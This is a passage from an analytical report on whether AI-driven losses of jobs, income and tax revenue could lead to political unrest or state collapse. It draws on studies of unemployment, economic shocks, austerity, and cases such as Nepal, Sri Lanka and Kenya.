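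One possible reason is that soldiers can buy information more cheaply from poor people, such as where the bombs are, and insurgents need secrecy more than they need extra men. Another is that checkpoints and curfews reduce attacks but also keep people from getting to work, in which case unemployment would not be preventing violence. Insurgents may also do better in a prosperous district because there is more to steal or tax.

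The study compared areas in places already at war and did not follow individual men, so it cannot show that unemployment is harmless in a peaceful country. But it does undermine the simple version of the theory, which should work best in wartime, when recruits can join an existing rebel movement.

*Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (2016), a study of individuals by Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan, gives the theory more support. Blattman and Annan ran an experiment among Liberian men, many of them former fighters, who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. A charity offered a randomly chosen group farm training, counselling, tools and supplies. Fourteen months after the programme ended, the men who had accepted the offer were farming more, earning more and spending less time on illegal work. They were also less interested in fighting as mercenaries in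 the war then under way in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire.

The men who changed most had not received their supplies and were expecting a cash payment later, so they had something to lose by leaving. Training without money or equipment seemed to do little, so the result doesn't support the retraining courses that governments often propose for displaced workers.

A similar experiment in northern Uganda had a different result. Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez studied a government programme that gave groups of young adults grants of about $382 a person to learn a trade and start a business. Four years later the recipients earned 38 per cent more than the comparison group but were no less likely to protest or behave antisocially.

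The difference probably comes from who took part. The Liberian men already knew how to fight and had recruiters nearby, so a small change in income could affect whether they joined an armed group. Most young people in Uganda had no such choice. Unemployment can therefore supply recruits to an existing armed group that has money and wants them, but job losses among accountants or call-centre workers do not create such a group where none exists.

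### Nepal, September 2025

Nepal had most of the conditions that writers on youth unrest describe. The World Bank estimated that about one in five young people in the labour force had no job. Hundreds of thousands of Nepalis left each year to work in the Gulf, Malaysia and elsewhere, and migrants sent home money worth more than a quarter of national income. Since abolishing its monarchy in 2008, the country had had more than a dozen governments, mostly led by the same few ageing men. In the weeks before the protests, young people shared videos of politicians' children with designer clothes and expensive cars.

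On 4 September 2025 the government ordered internet providers to block 26 social media platforms that had not registered with it, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube. The ban affected a very large number of people. It shut down the platforms where young people voiced their complaints and cut families off from relatives abroad.

Young protesters marched on parliament in Kathmandu on 8 September. Police opened fire, and 19 people died that day. The government lifted its social media ban the same night, but by then the shootings had become the main grievance. The next day crowds burned parliament, the Supreme Court and politicians' houses, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. GlobalMarkets' *Street fury a portent of global unrest if economies cannot generate jobs* also treats the ban as the point when the protests escalated.

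For a short time Nepal looked close to state collapse. Police abandoned their posts, and thousands of prisoners escaped from jail. More than 70 people died in the unrest. But the army stayed united, deployed soldiers to the streets, imposed a curfew, and helped arrange talks instead of taking power. On 12 September the president appointed Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, as interim prime minister, dissolved parliament and called elections for March 2026. It was debatable whether the constitution allowed her appointment, but officials went back to work under her.

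This was a regime crisis that lasted about four days, and the state survived it. Youth unemployment helps explain why so many people were ready to march, but not why they marched in September 2025. Unemployment had been high for years, and the political class had been unpopular for just as long. A forecaster watching the unemployment rate would have seen nothing unusual that summer. AI had no obvious part in the crisis.

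### The wider run of youth protests

Nepal's was one of many such movements. According to GlobalMarkets, deadly riots broke out in Indonesia when politicians awarded themselves new perks during a cost-of-living crisis, and fury over power and water shortages in Madagascar led to a coup. The outlet quotes Mark Cogan, a scholar of peace and conflict in Osaka, who sees a revolt by people of all ages who have run out of patience, rather than by one generation.

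The protesters' stated grievances support him. They repeatedly cite corruption, perks, blackouts and police violence, while jobs are more often a background issue. Bangladesh is the main exception. Its 2024 student protests began over a quota that reserved a large share of government jobs for veterans' descendants, and ended with Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fleeing the country. Because the state itself was rationing the good jobs, the shortage of work was a political issue from the start.

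A youth bulge wasn't necessary either. Bulgaria has one of the oldest populations in Europe, yet protests over the budget and corruption, in which young people were prominent, brought down its government in December 2025. In Iran, merchants angry about the falling currency began a protest that spread across the country in January 2026, and the security forces put it down with great bloodshed. The response of the government and its security forces mattered more to the outcome than the protesters' age or employment.

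We should be careful about drawing conclusions from a list like this, because it leaves out countries where equally frustrated young people did not protest, which get little coverage. The World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, expects 1.2 billion young people in developing countries to enter the workforce in the next decade, but only 400 million new jobs. Gaps of that size do not reliably bring down governments, or most governments in the developing world would already have fallen.

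### What AI had done to entry-level jobs by late 2026

The best evidence that AI is reducing opportunities for the young comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent.

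Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces experience less easily than textbook knowledge, which is most of what a beginner has to offer. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss, so total employment in the age group fell by about 2 per cent.

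The researchers stress that none of this proves AI is the cause. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference halved to 9 points when they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. Education could be a rival explanation, since the pandemic disrupted schooling, or it could be part of how AI affects jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 2 points in a national survey, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data.

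*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a monthly government survey to measure unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. It focused on June, July and August, when new graduates enter the labour market. The summer rate was 7.3 per cent in 2026, compared with 7.8 per cent in 2024 and 6.3 per cent in 2022, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). The rate had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching added nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

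The New York Fed series covers a wider group, graduates aged 22 to 27, including those with higher degrees. Their unemployment rate was 5.7 per cent at the end of 2025. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reports that it fell to 5.2 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year. That was still above the 3.6 per cent of March 2019. Underemployment was 42.5 per cent.

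These results can all be true at once. Payroll records count jobs in particular occupations, while unemployment surveys count people who are looking for work. If a graduate who would have become a programmer works in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower and underemployment is higher, but unemployment doesn't change. The payroll data also over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. A survey with few recent graduates can miss a moderate effect, so Fairlie and Wu's result is stronger evidence against a dramatic rise in unemployment than against a small one.

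Economists also disagree about how much of the fall in junior hiring is due to AI. Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, quotes David Deming of Harvard, who dates the fall to about six months before ChatGPT's release. He suspects remote work, because beginners are harder to train from afar, and Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence for this. Gaines also describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms, in which those that invested most in AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 per cent over two years. This is evidence against blaming AI, although firms that are already growing may have more money to spend on it.

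### Where young populations and exposed jobs overlap

AI exposure is highest in rich countries, most of which are ageing, while youth bulges are largest in poor countries, especially in sub-Saharan Africa. Urdal cites United Nations projections that by 2050 sub-Saharan Africa will be the only region where people aged 15 to 24 still make up more than a quarter of adults. Most young people in Niger or Chad farm or trade in markets, and AI is unlikely to take that work from them within a few years. China, by contrast, has an ageing population, and about one in five of its young people are unemployed, according to GlobalMarkets.

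The two risks are most likely to occur together in countries with young populations that sell office work abroad. The Philippines has a large call-centre industry, India sells software and back-office services, and Pakistan and Kenya have smaller industries of the same kind. Many of these jobs go to young graduates, and customers in rich countries decide whether to keep paying for them. A call centre in Manila can lose its contract when an American bank automates its customer service, so jobs can disappear even in countries without the computing power, electricity, data and skills that large AI systems need. Banga doubts that many developing countries have these. Georgieva cites IMF research on Asia and the Pacific which found that demand for workers in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by about 10 per cent, though demand for workers who could use AI was growing.

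Egypt and Tunisia are vulnerable because they already had more educated young people than good jobs before 2011. Where that is still true, even a modest fall in office hiring would make educated young people wait longer for a good job.

The Philippines and India have both fought long insurgencies, but the armed groups that could recruit the unemployed have recruited mainly in poor rural districts, far from the call centres. A dismissed call-centre worker is more likely to join a protest march. Such protests can bring down a government, as they did in Kathmandu, without causing the state to collapse.

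## Poverty and sudden falls in national income

Poor countries have more civil wars and failed democracies than rich ones, and political crises often follow a slump. These findings are separate, since a country can stay poor for a century without a crisis and a rich one can lose a tenth of its income in a year. AI is unlikely to make a rich country poor, but it could cause or deepen a slump. The evidence on sudden falls in income therefore matters more here, although it is weaker than the evidence on poverty.

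### Income and the survival of democracy

The best-known evidence on how income level relates to regime survival comes from *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi 1997), which followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990. It classed every regime as a democracy or a dictatorship and measured income per head in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. A democracy with an income below $1,000 had a 12.5 per cent chance of breaking down in any year, which implies an expected life of about eight years. The richest democracy to fall was Argentina's, with an income of $6,055 in 1975. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that level, and none of them fell.

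Their figures also separate years that followed a rise in income from years that followed a fall or no growth:

| Income per head (1985 dollars) | Breakdowns after income fell or stood still | Breakdowns after income rose |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 5 in 23 country-years (22%) | 4 in 49 (8%) |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 7 in 84 (8%) | 7 in 161 (4%) |
| 2,001 to 6,000 | 6 in 120 (5%) | 9 in 434 (2%) |
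| Above 6,000 | 1 in 136 (0.7%) | 0 in 604 |

Both the level of national income and changes in it matter. In the three lower income bands, a bad economic year at least roughly doubled the risk of breakdown, but a middle-income democracy in a slump was safer than a very poor one that was growing. The only breakdown in the top band was in Argentina.

A slump also took effect quickly. One bad year was enough, and growth in earlier years made no further difference. The task force's model forecasts two years ahead, so it could easily miss such a quick effect.

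Przeworski and Limongi overstate their evidence when they call democracy "impregnable" in rich countries. Their text mentions 252 years of economic crisis in wealthy democracies without a breakdown, but their table allows at most 136. As a rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in *n* independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*. The yearly risk could therefore be up to 0.4 per cent across the 736 years above the Argentine level, and up to about 2 per cent in the years of falling income alone. Years in the same country are not fully independent, so the true upper limits are higher.

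Other researchers have disputed whether income itself protects democracy. The link disappeared when economists compared each country with its own past, which suggests that something else made some countries both rich and democratic. The link reappeared in studies that went back to the mid-nineteenth century. Latin America fits the pattern poorly. *Level of Development and Democracy* reports that between 1945 and 1996, democracy there survived in some poor countries and faltered in some fairly prosperous ones.

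The finding is somewhat reassuring for a rich country hit by AI. American income per head was $18,073 in 1990, three times the Argentine level, so even a severe recession would leave the United States far above the threshold. But sorting countries into only democracies and dictatorships misses damage that stops short of dictatorship, such as the disputed democratic decline that the Center for Systemic Peace recorded in the United States in 2025.

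Przeworski and Limongi suggest that the pattern exists because people in rich countries have less to gain from seizing power and more to lose in the fight. A faction that loses an election in a rich democracy still lives well, and extra money is worth less to people who already have plenty. In a poor country, control of the state may be the only way to become comfortable. This explanation depends on the losers sharing in the country's wealth. If AI made a country richer while many of its people became poorer, average income would overstate how much those people had to lose.

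### Rainfall, growth and civil war in Africa

Measuring the effect of a slump on civil war is difficult because war also causes slumps. Investors leave when they expect fighting, so the economy may shrink before the fighting starts. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, therefore used rainfall, a cause of slumps that politics could not influence. In the median African country farmers irrigate only 1 per cent of cropland, so a dry year means a poor harvest and lower national income.

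"Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict" covers 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. It first estimates how much of each country's growth came from changes in rainfall, then tests whether that part of growth predicted armed conflict, using the same threshold of 25 deaths a year as Urdal. A fall of five percentage points in growth raised the likelihood of conflict the next year by more than 12 percentage points. This is an increase of nearly half, since conflict was under way in 27 per cent of country-years. The effect was no smaller in the richer or more democratic African countries.

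The direction of the estimated effect is more believable than its size. Rainfall explained little of the variation in growth, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of a five-point fall runs from about 2 to 24 points. The main result also combines new conflicts with old ones that continued. The estimated increase was again nearly half for major wars, those with at least 1,000 deaths in a year, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

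In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, a comment on the study, Ciccone (2011) criticised how it measured rain. Miguel and colleagues used the change in rainfall from one year to the next, but rainfall tends to return to normal after an unusual year. If a country gets 100 units of rain, then 130, then 100, the last change is a fall of 23 per cent, although there was no drought. When Ciccone used the amount of rain instead, he found that the original result depended on more conflict two years after *wet* years, which is hard to explain by failed harvests. In data up to 2009, he found no robust link between rain and conflict.

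Miguel and Satyanath, two of the original researchers, replied in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2011). They repeated the two-step analysis with the amount of rain and again found that lower growth led to more conflict, though the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.053). They also found that rain no longer predicted African growth after 1999. If so, the later data can test whether dry weather causes conflict, but not whether lost income does.

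That is a fair answer about the later years, but the result for the earlier ones depends on a weak link between rain and growth and on how researchers handle the rainfall figures. The study is some evidence that sudden losses of income can lead to fighting in poor farming countries, but its headline number should not go into a forecast about AI.

### Export prices and new wars

Changes in world commodity prices provide another test of whether sudden falls in income cause conflict. A small exporter of cocoa or tin has little influence over the price, so a sudden fall is close to random for that country. In *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman (2014) measured how changes in the prices of each country's exports affected conflict. They found no effect on new conflicts, even from "large shocks in high-risk nations". Rising prices did seem to make existing wars somewhat shorter and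 less deadly.

Bazzi (2014), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Conflict*, a set of lecture slides on the same research, lists the high-risk groups in the study, which covered 65 commodities between 1957 and 2007. They included the poorest countries, sub-Saharan Africa and partial democracies with factionalism. The last group is the most useful for judging the risk from AI. If economic shocks triggered wars in countries already divided into hostile blocs, price falls should have started wars there more often than elsewhere, and they did not. The test covers only armed conflict, so shocks might still have led to coups or other regime changes. Bazzi also warns that "absence of evidence" is not evidence of absence.

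A recent reanalysis strengthens that warning. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, used the same data on 118 low- and middle-income countries but fixed the weight of each commodity in the price index. Bazzi and Blattman had updated the weights as a country's exports changed. Political trouble can disrupt farming and trade years before a war, so an index with changing weights reflects the early effects of the crisis as well as prices. With fixed weights, a typical rise in farm prices (one standard deviation) cut the chance of a new civil war by about 30 per cent.

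This is a good technical reason to doubt the earlier finding of no effect, at least for farm products. The absolute change is still small. If a fall in prices has the opposite effect to a rise, a yearly risk of 2 per cent would increase to about 2.6 per cent.

The type of income a country loses also seems to matter. Bazzi describes research on Colombia by Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas, who found that violence increased in coffee districts when the price of coffee fell, and in oil districts when the price of oil rose. Coffee employs many people, so when its price falls, they give up less income by fighting. Oil employs few people, and a higher price makes the oil more worth fighting over.

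Call centres, like coffee farms, employ many people, while data centres are closer to oil fields, which employ few. An economy that lost call centres and gained data centres could have the same national income but more reasons for conflict. This is only an analogy, and it applies best where armed groups already exist, as they did in Colombia.

### Politics after a financial crash

Rich democracies have had too few civil wars for studies like these, but they have had many banking crises. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *The political aftermath of financial crises*, compared more than 800 elections in 20 advanced democracies between 1870 and 2014. In the five years after a crisis, the far right's share of the vote rose by about a third on average, for example from 9 per cent to about 12. The far left did not gain to the same extent.

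Governing also became harder after the crises since the Second World War, as government majorities shrank and parliaments split into more parties. Street protest more than doubled, with demonstrations almost tripling and riots doubling. Most of these effects had faded after ten years, but the number of parties remained higher.

Ordinary recessions and very deep slumps without a financial crisis had little or no effect of this kind. Funke and colleagues think voters may forgive a government for an oil shock but blame it for a banking crisis, especially if it then rescues the banks. If they are right, the cause of an AI recession would matter as much as its depth. The public might well find it inexcusable if a speculative boom failed and the companies behind it then received help.

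A fall in AI share prices alone would not match these cases, because the full study, *Going to Extremes* (2015), counted only systemic banking crises and deliberately excluded stock-market crashes. If losses on AI stayed with shareholders, the better precedent would be the dot-com crash of 2000, which ruined many investors without causing a systemic banking crisis.

Debt makes the milder outcome less certain. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, an IMF analysis (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), looked at 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies financed one another. The deals involved about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If one of the main companies could not keep its promises, its partners' expected revenue would fall, and so would the value of the debt that depends on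 that revenue. Whether this became a banking crisis would depend on how much of the debt banks hold or have lent against.

Several European democracies fell during the Depression of the 1930s, but they were much poorer than today's European democracies. Przeworski and Limongi put German income in 1933 at roughly $1,500 in 1985 dollars, a quarter of the level above which no democracy fell in their data. A financial crash caused by AI would therefore probably give a rich democracy several years of weak governments and stronger radical parties rather than bring it down. Those years could do more damage in a country that is already factional.

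The crash could reach poor countries by reducing demand for their exports. Bazzi describes research by Nicolas Berman and Mathieu Couttenier on how sub-Saharan African countries were affected by banking crises in their trading partners. The lost demand affected where people fought and how intensely, but did not necessarily start new wars.

### How AI could cut a country's income

AI is more likely to raise world output than to lower it. Georgieva estimates that it could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, and in 2026 the AI investment boom was already lifting growth in the United States and in the Asian countries that supply the hardware. A country could still lose income if it earns less from exports, its migrants send less money home, or more profits go to foreign owners.

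India and the Philippines have the most to lose from automated office work. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, estimated the industry's exports at about $224 billion in the year to March 2025, roughly 6 per cent of GDP. The Philippine industry, which includes call centres, earned about $38 billion in 2024, roughly 8 per cent of GDP.

Neither industry was shrinking. Nasscom counted 5.8 million jobs in the Indian industry, 126,000 more than a year earlier, and the Philippine industry expected to grow from 1.8 million workers to 1.9 million during 2025. But Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest software exporter, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, 2 per cent of its staff, though its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch rather than AI.

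If AI destroyed a fifth of these exports within three years, the direct loss would be a little over 1 per cent of GDP in India and about 1.6 per cent in the Philippines, or around half a percentage point a year in each. Lost spending by the dismissed workers might double the loss. Both economies had been growing by more than 4 per cent a year, so national income would grow more slowly but would not fall. The shock would be severe for Bengaluru and Manila and for the graduates who had counted on these jobs, but it would be much smaller than the income shocks in the African study.

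Some countries are at greater risk from a fall in remittances, although AI threatens this income less directly. Filipinos abroad send home about as much as the call-centre industry earns, but many of them are nurses, sailors and domestic workers, whose jobs are hard to automate. The same is true of most Nepali labourers in the Gulf. A recession in the countries where they work could still send them home. Nepal, which had a regime crisis in 2025, receives more than a quarter of its national income from migrants, so losing a fifth of that money would cost it about 5 per cent of national income at once. Miguel and colleagues linked shocks of this size to more conflict.

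Profits that go abroad are harder to see in the statistics. A foreign-owned call centre in Manila might sell $100 million of services a year and pay $60 million in wages. If it replaced half its staff with its owner's software and kept all its customers, Philippine exports and GDP would stay the same, but $30 million that used to be Filipino wages would become profit for the foreign owner. If it rented the software from an American AI company for $30 million instead, the payment would be an import and Philippine GDP would fall by that amount. Gross national income, which leaves out profits earned by foreigners, would fall in both cases, so it is the better figure to watch.

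AI would probably cause a real fall in national income in countries like these only if several losses came at once, most plausibly in a worldwide recession. After a rough adjustment for inflation, India and the Philippines are still below the Argentine income level. They fall in the range where Przeworski and Limongi found that a democracy's yearly risk of breakdown was about 2 per cent in good times and 5 per cent in bad. India has been a democracy for most of its history since independence, at much lower incomes than today's, so the average for that range probably overstates its risk.

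### When output rises and pay falls

All of these studies measure national income or something close to it. That worked well enough when wages and output usually moved in the same direction, but AI could make them diverge.

In an economy that produces 100 units a year with a labour share of 57 per cent, workers receive 57 units and owners of capital receive 43. If AI raises output by 10 per cent and the labour share falls to 47 per cent, total pay falls by 9 per cent, to 51.7 units (47 per cent of 110), while owners' income rises by 36 per cent, to 58.3. If the population is unchanged, GDP per head rises by 10 per cent, so a model in which higher GDP per head predicts a lower risk of state collapse will produce a lower estimate of that risk even though workers have become poorer.

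With output up by 10 per cent, total pay falls once the labour share drops below about 51.8 per cent. That is a fall of less than ten points, but it would still be a remarkable change within a few years.

Total pay, like GDP, does not show how losses are distributed. A 9 per cent fall could mean that everyone takes a modest cut, or that one worker in eleven loses a whole income and the rest lose nothing. The white-collar case is closer to the second, which is probably worse for those who lose their incomes and easier for everyone else to ignore. The state could also use taxes and benefits to return part of the owners' gain to workers, if it managed to collect the money.

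Infant mortality, which the task force's model uses instead of GDP, would not reveal the problem either. Median household income, employment and consumption would better show how workers were faring. Rich countries publish these figures regularly, but in many poor countries surveys are years apart. Estimates of the labour share there are also partly guesswork, because a farmer's or market trader's income combines pay for work with a return on what they own.

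## Fiscal stress and the loss of tax revenue

A government can replace lost wages with benefits only if it has the money. Fiscal stress is a gap between a state's revenue and its obligations that the state cannot readily close by taxing, borrowing or cutting spending. A state can have high debt without fiscal stress, and the reverse is also possible. Just before the French Revolution, Britain owed much more than France relative to the size of its economy, but lenders trusted Parliament to raise the taxes to repay them. The French crown had no such backing, and it ran out of credit in 1788.

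The United States is a modern case of high debt without fiscal stress. *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* (Rainey, 2026) reports that its gross national debt has reached $40 trillion and that it pays more in interest than it spends on defence, yet it still ran a deficit of $409 billion in October 2026. A state that could not borrow would have had to leave some bills unpaid that month. The task force found no significant effect of public debt on instability, which is unsurprising if the danger lies in losing the ability to borrow, since the size of a debt does not measure that ability. The fiscal part of the Political Stress Index has the same weakness because it also uses debt to measure the state's finances.

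### How a shortage of money breaks a regime

Soldiers and officials who go unpaid may stop obeying orders. If the government cuts subsidies or services to keep paying them, people who relied on that support may protest. If it tries to tax the rich instead, they may refuse to pay or demand a share of power in return.

Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) explains the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by fiscal stress. Military rivalry with stronger states forced old monarchies to find more money, and powerful landowners obstructed efforts to raise it. France had borrowed to fight in the American War of Independence. In 1787 an assembly of nobles and clergy refused the king's tax reforms, and by 1788 interest and repayments made up about half of royal spending. The crown suspended some of its payments and called the Estates-General, a national assembly that had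 not met since 1614. This gave the crown's opponents a place to organise.

Goldstone's 1991 book puts more weight on population growth but gives fiscal crisis much the same role. Charles I of England had to recall Parliament in 1640 because he could not pay for a war against the Scots. In Ming China, frontier garrisons mutinied over unpaid wages. By the usual account, Li Zicheng, the rebel who took Beijing in 1644, had worked at a government post station until the court cut the postal service to save money.

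These examples illustrate the mechanism well but are poor evidence of how often it operates, because both writers started from revolutions. Goldstone also checked the quiet periods between revolutions, but that helps only a little because he was checking population growth. Neither Charles nor Louis XVI had a central bank or the IMF to turn to. A modern government that issues its own currency can nearly always pay its soldiers something, although inflation may make the money worth much less.

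### Spending cuts and unrest in Europe

*Austerity and anarchy*, by Ponticelli and Voth, provides the best modern evidence on austerity, covering 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008. It counts demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted coups reported in the New York Times. In years when government spending was growing as a share of GDP, countries averaged fewer than 1.4 such incidents. Small cuts made no difference, but the average was 2.7 with cuts of more than 3 per cent of GDP and about 4 with cuts of 5 per cent or more.

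Those averages overstate the effect of the cuts, because deep cuts tend to come in troubled countries and years. After allowing for lasting differences between countries, economic growth, population and type of regime, Ponticelli and Voth found that a cut of 2.5 per cent of GDP was associated with 0.16 more incidents a year per 10 million people, compared with a usual rate of 0.72. A country the size of Sweden would see roughly one extra incident every six years.

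A slump could still cause both the cuts and the unrest. To address this, Ponticelli and Voth used only the part of each country's cuts that its neighbours' earlier budgets predicted, reasoning that governments learn from those nearby. Cuts were still associated with more unrest. But protest also spreads across borders, as it did in 1968, so a neighbour's past can affect a country's unrest without changing its budget.

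Most of the extra incidents were riots, demonstrations and strikes, with little sign of more coups or assassinations. The link was weak in autocracies and clear only in democracies, where protest is safer. Tax rises had small and insignificant effects. Ponticelli and Voth also cite research by Alberto Alesina and others showing that governments typically don't lose votes after austerity. This is decent evidence that deep cuts cause unrest in Europe, but almost no evidence that they cause European states to collapse.

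### When the oil price falls

Oil exporters offer a purer test of lost revenue because a government can lose half its income in a year for reasons outside its control. In *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World, 1960–1999* (2004), Benjamin Smith compared 107 developing countries through the price boom of the 1970s and the bust of the 1980s. Protest increased during the bust in the countries most dependent on oil exports, but their regimes were no more likely to fall. This fits Bazzi and Blattman's finding that falls in export prices did not start new wars, even in high-risk countries.

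One reason may be that governments save or borrow during good years and have built up loyal networks by the time revenue falls. Venezuela's economy shrank by roughly three quarters after the oil price fell in 2014, and millions of people left, but Nicolás Maduro remained in power for years afterwards. Oil prices also recover, and lenders who expect a recovery will lend to a government until it comes. They would not have that reason to lend if income shifted permanently away from wages.

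The Soviet Union fits this reassuring picture least well. The oil price roughly halved in 1986, and the government borrowed abroad and printed money instead of raising food prices. In 1991 the republics kept most of the taxes they owed Moscow. The central government lost its revenue to other politicians inside the same state, much as the French crown had failed to get money from its nobles. But the collapse came five years after the oil shock, and nationalism and political reform contributed a great deal to it in that time.

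### Sri Lanka in 2022 and Kenya in 2024

Sri Lanka's government caused much of its own revenue loss. In late 2019 President Gotabaya Rajapaksa cut value-added tax, a tax on sales, from 15 to 8 per cent and abolished several other taxes. Tax revenue dropped from about 12 per cent of GDP to about 8 per cent within a year, just as the pandemic shut down tourism. Lenders stopped refinancing the country's foreign debt, and the government used up its dollars. In April 2022 it suspended payments on that debt. By May the finance minister put usable foreign reserves at under $50 million, less than the cost of a day's normal imports.

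People queued for days for fuel and had power cuts of up to 13 hours. Protesters forced out the prime minister, Mahinda Rajapaksa, in May. On 9 July they occupied the residence of his brother, the president, who fled abroad and resigned. Parliament then elected a successor under the constitution, and soldiers cleared the main protest camp. The IMF agreed to a loan of about $3 billion the next year, and voters replaced the government in a normal election in 2024.

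Sri Lanka was short of dollars, but it could still print rupees to pay state employees, and the new prime minister said in May 2022 that he would have to. Inflation reached about 70 per cent that September, which severely cut the real pay of every soldier and clerk, but they stayed at their posts.

Kenya's crisis began when its government tried to avoid one like Sri Lanka's. The government was spending about a third of its revenue on interest, and in 2024 President William Ruto proposed taxes that would have raised about $2.7 billion. They included VAT on bread, which he dropped before the main vote. Protests spread across the country, organised largely by young people on social media. On 25 June crowds broke into parliament and police fired on them. At least 39 people died over two weeks. Ruto refused to sign the bill on 26 June, dismissed nearly all his cabinet in July, and covered the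 shortfall with spending cuts and more borrowing. He stayed in office, and parliament passed milder versions of some of the taxes that December.

Kenya's experience is hard to reconcile with the European finding that tax rises have little effect on unrest. One reason may be that Europeans can usually see the services their taxes pay for, while the Kenyan bill would have raised the price of everyday goods for people who thought that politicians stole the revenue. An older study of South America in the 1980s, which Ponticelli and Voth cite, found that unrest rose in the run-up to austerity and fell once governments carried it out. Unrest also rose in Kenya beforehand, but too little of the programme survived to show whether it would have fallen afterwards.

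Sri Lanka's president resigned and Kenya's government withdrew its finance bill, but both states kept functioning. Fiscal stress can therefore lead to a regime crisis within months in countries with weak credit, but a state collapses only if something else also goes wrong.

### How advanced AI could shrink the tax base

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) examines what would happen to taxation if machines could do virtually all paid work. It divides the change into stages. In the first, AI takes over most jobs, but people still consume most of what the economy produces.

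A tax on wages can raise only a fraction of wages. At a rate of 25 per cent, it raises about 14 per cent of national output when labour's share of output is 57 per cent, but only 2.5 per cent when labour's share is 10 per cent. Korinek and Lockwood prove that the most a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share approaches one.

They propose that the state tax consumption instead. A constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a tax on existing wealth, because people pay it when they spend, whatever the source of the money. It taxes even shareholders who have never had a job, without discouraging new investment.

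Later, AI systems might absorb a growing share of output as well as producing it. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives the example of an AI company that runs itself and reinvests most of its surplus in data centres and power plants. It would pay few wages, support little human consumption and report little profit. The state would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly, choosing how much to take and how much to leave growing, as a forester does with timber. In a simple version of the model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4 per cent.

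Korinek and Lockwood's self-running company, which they call hypothetical, has no bearing on the next few years, but the loss of labour income does, in a much weaker form than they analyse. Their tax plan also needs the consent of people with power. Voters in Kenya protested against consumption taxes in the street, and the owners of AI companies could resist taxes on capital by lobbying or moving their profits. Even a sound plan could therefore fail for the same political reasons as the French king's.

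In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) point out that well-paid office workers' share of tax is far larger than their share of the workforce. They calculate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. Even that would not replace the lost revenue if competition pushed the price of AI down to its running costs. AI firms would then earn little profit, other firms would have to cut their prices to compete, and the gains would go untaxed to customers through cheaper goods.

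### Testing ITIF's reply

ITIF replied in May 2026 with a simple calculation that starts with labour receiving 57 per cent of American national income and federal revenue of about $4.7 trillion. A year of normal growth would raise revenue to about $4.9 trillion, so the labour share would have to fall to about 52 per cent that year to push revenue back below $4.7 trillion. If the share then stayed at that level, growth would restore revenue by the following year. To hold revenue below its starting level for a decade, the labour share would have to keep falling, to about 21 per cent. Between the 1950s and 2023, the labour share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 per cent.

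The arithmetic behind this is easy to reconstruct. Revenue stands still when the fall in the labour share equals

(T/τ) × g/(1 + g),

where T is total tax as a share of GDP, τ is the tax lost on each dollar that stops being wages, and g is growth. ITIF uses 17 per cent for τ, and its figures imply about the same for T. With growth of 4.3 per cent the answer is 4.1 points, and since ITIF tried only whole numbers, it got 52.

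Growth of more than 4 per cent a year must include inflation, because the American economy has grown by only about 2 per cent a year in real terms. Inflation raises the state's bills as well as its revenue. At 2 per cent real growth, a fall of about two points is enough to reduce what the revenue can buy.

The tax rate ITIF assumes for labour also looks too low. If three quarters of federal revenue comes from labour, as Korinek and Lockwood report, the average rate on labour income must be about 22 per cent. Combined with ITIF's growth rate, that reduces the necessary fall from about four percentage points to three.

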